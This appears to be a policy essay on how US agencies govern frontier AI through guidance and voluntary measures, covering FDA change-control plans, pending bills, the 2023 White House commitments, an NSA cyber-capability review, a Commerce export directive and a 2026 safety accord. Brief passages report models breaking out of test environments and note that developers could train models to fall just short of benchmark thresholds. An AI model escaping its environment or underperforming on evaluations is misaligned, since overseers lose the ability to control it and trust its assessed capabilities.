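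How closely companies follow agency guidance depends mostly on how the regulatory program works. A company that needs approval before it can sell a product tends to follow guidance closely, because even a delay can cost more than compliance. A company that deals with the same agency repeatedly wants to keep the agency's trust. Some large firms also employ compliance staff who are inclined to do what the agency recommends. A business that faces only a small chance of a modest penalty has much more freedom to disagree.

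Parrillo also looked at why officials apply guidance rigidly and found that the reasons were often mundane. Considering an exception takes staff time, and granting one invites competitors to complain of favoritism. Refusing every request takes less work and looks fairer. Parrillo recommended "principled flexibility", in which officials grant exceptions with written reasons and then treat similar cases the same way. This requires money and managers' attention, which agencies may not have.

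The interviewees were not a random sample, so the study explains how pressure arises but doesn't show how common it is. It is still the critics' best evidence about the effect of guidance, though both studies weaken their claims about agencies' motives. An agency acting in good faith can leave a company with no practical choice but to follow its guidance. If Parrillo is right, a disclaimer of the kind the Guidance Clarity Act requires would do little for a company that needs the agency's approval. AI developers don't need a general federal license, but those that sell to the government or depend on its export decisions have the kind of repeated dealings Parrillo describes.

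### How the FDA lets AI medical devices change

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a good test case because it must authorize many medical devices before they can be sold. Suppose a company sells software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke, and wants to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission to the agency. That system suits a device that changes every few years, but an AI developer might want to retrain its model several times a year.

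In 2019 the FDA proposed in a discussion paper that a company describe future changes to a device in advance, in a "predetermined change control plan", which the agency would review together with the device. In 2020 the FDA authorized heart-ultrasound software that had such a plan.

In December 2022, Congress gave predetermined change control plans a clear legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets the FDA approve these plans, and a company needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The statute gives little detail about what makes a good plan for an AI model.

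The FDA's draft guidance of April 2023 filled in much of that by recommending a plan with three parts. In the stroke example, the company would first describe the planned retraining. It would then set out a protocol for collecting the new scans, testing the retrained model and releasing the update, including the performance the model must reach. Finally, it would assess the benefits and risks of the change and explain how its tests control the risks. If the retrained model failed the agreed tests, the company could not release it under the plan. The plan also would not cover turning the software into a tumor detector, because that would be a new intended use.

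The public had 90 days to comment on the draft. A 1997 law requires the FDA, unlike most agencies, to seek public participation on its more important guidance. The agency revised the document after considering the comments and issued the final version in December 2024. The final version kept the three-part structure but widened the scope from devices that use machine learning to AI-enabled devices generally.

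Defenders of guidance can fairly claim this as a success. Congress would have written testing protocols poorly, and the FDA can revise its advice as methods improve. But the final guidance came twenty months after the draft and more than five years after the discussion paper, so consultation removed much of the speed advantage. The delay did less harm than it might have because companies could already submit plans under the statute.

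The FDA example also had authorization from Congress and a chance for the public to comment, both of which Crews says most guidance lacks. No comparable statute authorized the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The FDA's success is therefore weak evidence for guidance that an agency issues on its own authority.

### Two reasons for wanting a statute

The FDA's guidance works partly because the agency can keep a device off the market. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, argues that no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong with a frontier model. Many people conclude that Congress should legislate, but for different reasons.

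Safety advocates worry that companies can refuse to take part in voluntary oversight. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) supports the cybersecurity benchmarks in Executive Order 14409, but argues that a voluntary review can't bind a reckless developer, or one that cooperates today and changes its mind next year. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked for independent audits and mandatory standards set by the government. They called companies' recent transparency promises a step forward that reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

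Rule-of-law critics worry more about officials who don't accept a company's refusal. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the White House science office, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary order had become a licensing regime in practice, and that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a license. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, likewise describes "de facto licensing" without explicit authority from Congress. A statute would not stop a president from overreaching, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that it would set a standard that companies could cite and courts could enforce.

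A single law could serve both groups by setting requirements for companies and stating the limits of what officials may demand. The two groups could still disagree about almost everything in it. A safety advocate may consider a narrow, well-defined licensing power too weak, and Thierer would probably oppose that power however clearly Congress defined it.

*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) suggests that soft law can come first and harden into binding law later. Its main example is the cybersecurity framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published as voluntary guidance in 2014. In 2017 the White House made federal agencies use it, with their technology budgets at stake. The framework then spread through government contracts, and several states gave organizations with compliant security programs legal protection against data-breach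 lawsuits. By contrast, the Obama administration's voluntary privacy principles of 2012 did not become binding law. The draft bill based on them found no sponsor, and the government had no budget or purchasing power with which to pressure companies such as Facebook.

Liu recommends the same approach for AI because the government is a large AI customer. But the cybersecurity framework hardened into binding requirements largely through executive orders, memos and contracts, and Liu sees avoiding the slow route through Congress as an advantage. Crews would call much of this regulatory dark matter. Liu notes that the framework is still voluntary for private critical infrastructure as a whole.

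### The bills before Congress

Congress had three main frontier AI proposals in early December 2026 and had passed none. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. That suits the groups behind the September letter, which asked Congress to leave states free to go further, but Cato and R Street want such an override more than anything else in a federal bill.

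The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. It grew out of their longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws (*Congress Should Do Something*). The original FRONTIER bill required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan has since revised it, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would meet only part of what safety advocates ask for.

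Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. The bill would address the complaint that Congress never authorized the practice, but not objections to licensing itself.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow.

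The prospects are hard to judge. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Like the GOOD Act, any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends will have to start again in the next one, which Democrats will control. Londono (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*) expects the next Congress to favor heavy regulation, but thinks the threat of a presidential veto could produce something lighter. Even if the SAFE AI draft passed quickly, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

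## What AI companies did under voluntary federal measures

While those bills are pending, federal oversight of frontier models rests mainly on measures that companies can legally refuse. Crews's warnings and the case for soft law both assume that such measures change what companies do. To test this, it helps to know whether a company was obeying a binding order under a statute, agreeing to a request from officials who could issue one, or choosing freely, but outsiders often can't tell.

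### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties and were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order did not cancel them.

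In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if material it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed about 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

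The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Content provenance | Watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made audio and images | 92% |
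| Public reporting | Reports on what models can do, their limits and their safety tests | 64% |
| Societal risk research | Work on safety, privacy and the protection of children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Sharing safety information with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Tests in which insiders and outside experts look for dangerous behavior | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support for work on problems such as climate change, and for education | 35% |
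| Third-party reporting | Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Model weight security | Protection of unreleased models against theft | 23% |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model. Weight security is the weakest area whether its score is 23 percent or 17 percent, the figure in the abstract. The figures differ because the introduction lists Palantir among the companies with no points, but Palantir has full marks in the detailed scores.

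Security is also the area where the method works least well, because a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that for each security indicator, public evidence showed at least one company meeting it, so others could probably disclose more.

Public reporting is a better test because it is the only commitment in which companies promised to publish anything, so a failure to publish is much closer to a broken promise. All sixteen companies published what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five earned the point for publishing safety evaluations. These scores may still overstate the breaches, because the study scored each company's flagship model, which the commitment did not necessarily cover. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, and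 the September version covered only models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

The score for provenance is high partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks. The eight companies that did make them still averaged 84 percent. Most of those eight sat on the steering committee of an industry body that sets provenance standards, so they had an existing way to comply and a say in its design.

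The study can't show that the commitments caused any of this, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The first seven signatories scored 69 percent on average, and the September group scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House mostly got companies to promise things they were already doing.

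There are some signs that the commitments influenced companies. They asked companies to set up or join a forum for sharing safety practices, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in the same month. Its six members later had the six highest scores. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for risk assessments, and they were the only two signatories to earn the point for sharing non-public information with government. Both steps fit the commitments, though the companies may have already planned them.

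### A voluntary review, then a binding order

Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had asked developers to give the government 90 days of early access. The White House postponed the signing amid concern about overregulation and cut the period to 30 days.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building would be covered,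 then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. Because the partners would get early access after the government's 30 days, the public could wait considerably longer than a month.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance requirement for new models. This limits only what agencies can do under that section, and section 5 preserves every power they hold under other laws. Section 5 also says that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a company could not sue the government for violating section 3(c).

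Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter.

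Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying with a US order limiting foreign access. It said the government had given no specific details of its security concern (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026)). The government had not published its letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analyzed it.

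This directive was a binding order, so it was neither guidance nor a test of voluntary compliance. But the public had no chance to comment on it and could not read the text, two features of dark matter that Crews objects to. Its legal basis was also uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export-control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology, to regulate the mere use of a model. Commerce ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*. It was in force for only eighteen days, so a court had little time to rule on its legal basis, and the threat of another such letter remains.

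OpenAI also restricted the launch of its GPT-5.6 model. This restriction is harder to classify, because a company may limit a launch on its own judgment, at an official's request or under an order, and its customers would see the same limits in each case. OpenAI would have found it hard to treat any request from officials after June 12 as optional, even if nobody mentioned Anthropic.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk shows how an open dispute with the government can hurt a company. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In September, the appeals court let the designation stand by a 2-1 vote, despite the California ruling against a parallel designation.

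### The unpublished framework

Agencies finished the review framework around August 1, the deadline in the order. They showed it to companies but did not publish it.

The framework excludes open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. The executive order contains no such exclusion, so agencies made this substantive policy choice themselves, in a document the public could not see. A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that the framework assumes a developer releases a model in stages, first to the government and then to trusted partners, and an open-weight release often has no such stages. But a check before release is more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones, because Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 when Commerce objected, while a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

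Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued on September 1 to obtain records about the framework. On September 9 a coalition of groups from the left and right wrote to Trump. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praises the administration's efforts on AI but argues that the framework must be public and that the government should develop it transparently.

The government has a good security case for keeping the benchmarks classified. A published test of hacking ability could show attackers which techniques worry the NSA most. Developers could also train a model to do well on the test, or to fall just short of the threshold. These arguments apply to the tests and perhaps to the threshold, but not to most of the procedure, including who receives a model, when the 30 days start, how officials choose trusted partners, what happens if they find a problem, and whether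 a developer can contest the result. The order calls for a classified benchmarking process but does not say that the framework should be classified. It requires confidentiality for the models that companies hand over, but the government could protect those and still publish the rules for handling them.

Secrecy also makes the framework hard to evaluate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Without the framework's text and a list of participants, outsiders can't tell whether any of this has happened. A company that felt pushed into taking part would also have no published procedure to cite if officials asked for more and, as of early December,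 no statute either.

### Why companies cooperate

Critics say companies joined the review because they feared sanctions, and this explanation became much more plausible in June. The companies that saw the framework in August knew that Commerce had recently forced a competitor's best models off the market. This is evidence that the government had a power and would use it, but it does not show that any particular company joined for that reason, and nobody can observe what companies would have done if Commerce had sent no letter. If a developer were known to have refused without being penalized, that would be much better evidence that the review is voluntary in practice.

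Fear of punishment explains the 2023 commitments less well, since signatories who expected it would probably have documented more than half of what they promised. Wang and colleagues identify the lack of any monitoring as a key design flaw.

Commercial interest fits the 2023 pattern better, since companies did best where disclosure helped sell the product or an industry standard already existed. It matters in 2026 too. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. TechTarget questions whether the review will be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for their contracts. For those companies, commercial interest and fear are hard to separate, because the government can also take a contract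 away. Parrillo found something similar among companies that deal repeatedly with the same agency.

Companies may also cooperate to protect their reputations, but only if the public can see what they do. Concern for their reputations could have encouraged companies to publish more after 2023, and the scores suggest that it did so unevenly. It gives them little reason to take part in a confidential review, since few people would know who had refused. Keeping the framework private probably made the government more dependent on contracts and the threat of sanctions.

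Some executives seem to share the government's concern about risk. Anthropic and OpenAI gave federal testers access to their models well before the 2026 directive. After the directive, Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A company that wanted only to avoid sanctions would have little reason to ask for a permanent blocking power. But a clear statute would also protect Anthropic from another unexplained letter, so self-interest could also explain the statement.

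The 2023 record suggests that unmonitored promises have weak and uneven effects, mostly where compliance is easy. Cooperation in 2026 may be stronger, but the government had much more leverage by then, and the framework's effect cannot be separated from that of the June letter.

### From a voluntary accord to prosecutors' guidance

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed an order the same day telling agencies to use "super intelligence," the accord's new term for AI.

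The accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) asks frontier developers for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should also assess it. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

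The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached beyond their test environments, so the signatories had their own reasons to want better controls. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

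The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who should check a company's work. But the reports go to the company's own board, and neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions a duty to publish them. Five of the six signatories, all except xAI, had also signed the 2023 commitments, under which outsiders could verify little without published evidence.

The accord soon came to be used for a purpose not stated in its text. In November the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its civil and criminal enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). On December 3 the department announced guidance that prosecutors will use to evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026). These programs are companies' internal systems for preventing and detecting violations of the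 law.

Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the nine-page memo cites the accord as existing guidance. The memo says companies should have rigorous internal controls to ensure their technology works as planned, and should find and fix problems quickly. Its cover page says the memo "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular testing method or compliance structure. On this account, the accord is a reference point for good practice. Smalley does not report any penalty in the memo for ignoring the accord or any protection for following it.

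That could still matter a great deal to a company under investigation. According to Smalley, prosecutors deciding whether to bring charges will consider how well a company's leaders understand AI risks and whether they have suitable controls. Prosecutors may give credit for a serious program even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. Telling an AI system to follow the law is not enough. A company should be ready to explain what its AI has permission to do, how it tracks risks and how managers respond to incidents.

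Prosecutors would still need evidence of a crime under existing law, and the memo says that unplanned AI behavior does not by itself create criminal liability. In that respect it is much milder than EPA's 1998 monitoring guidance, which expanded companies' obligations. It also seems consistent with Bondi's 2025 prohibition, because it guides how prosecutors use discretion they already have.

Six companies signed the accord, which is about frontier models, but the Justice Department's memo also covers companies that only use AI, such as banks and hospitals. On their lawyers' advice, these companies might adopt some of the accord's controls in case prosecutors ask about them. The department can revise the memo without notice and comment, and has already said it may add to the memo as AI develops.
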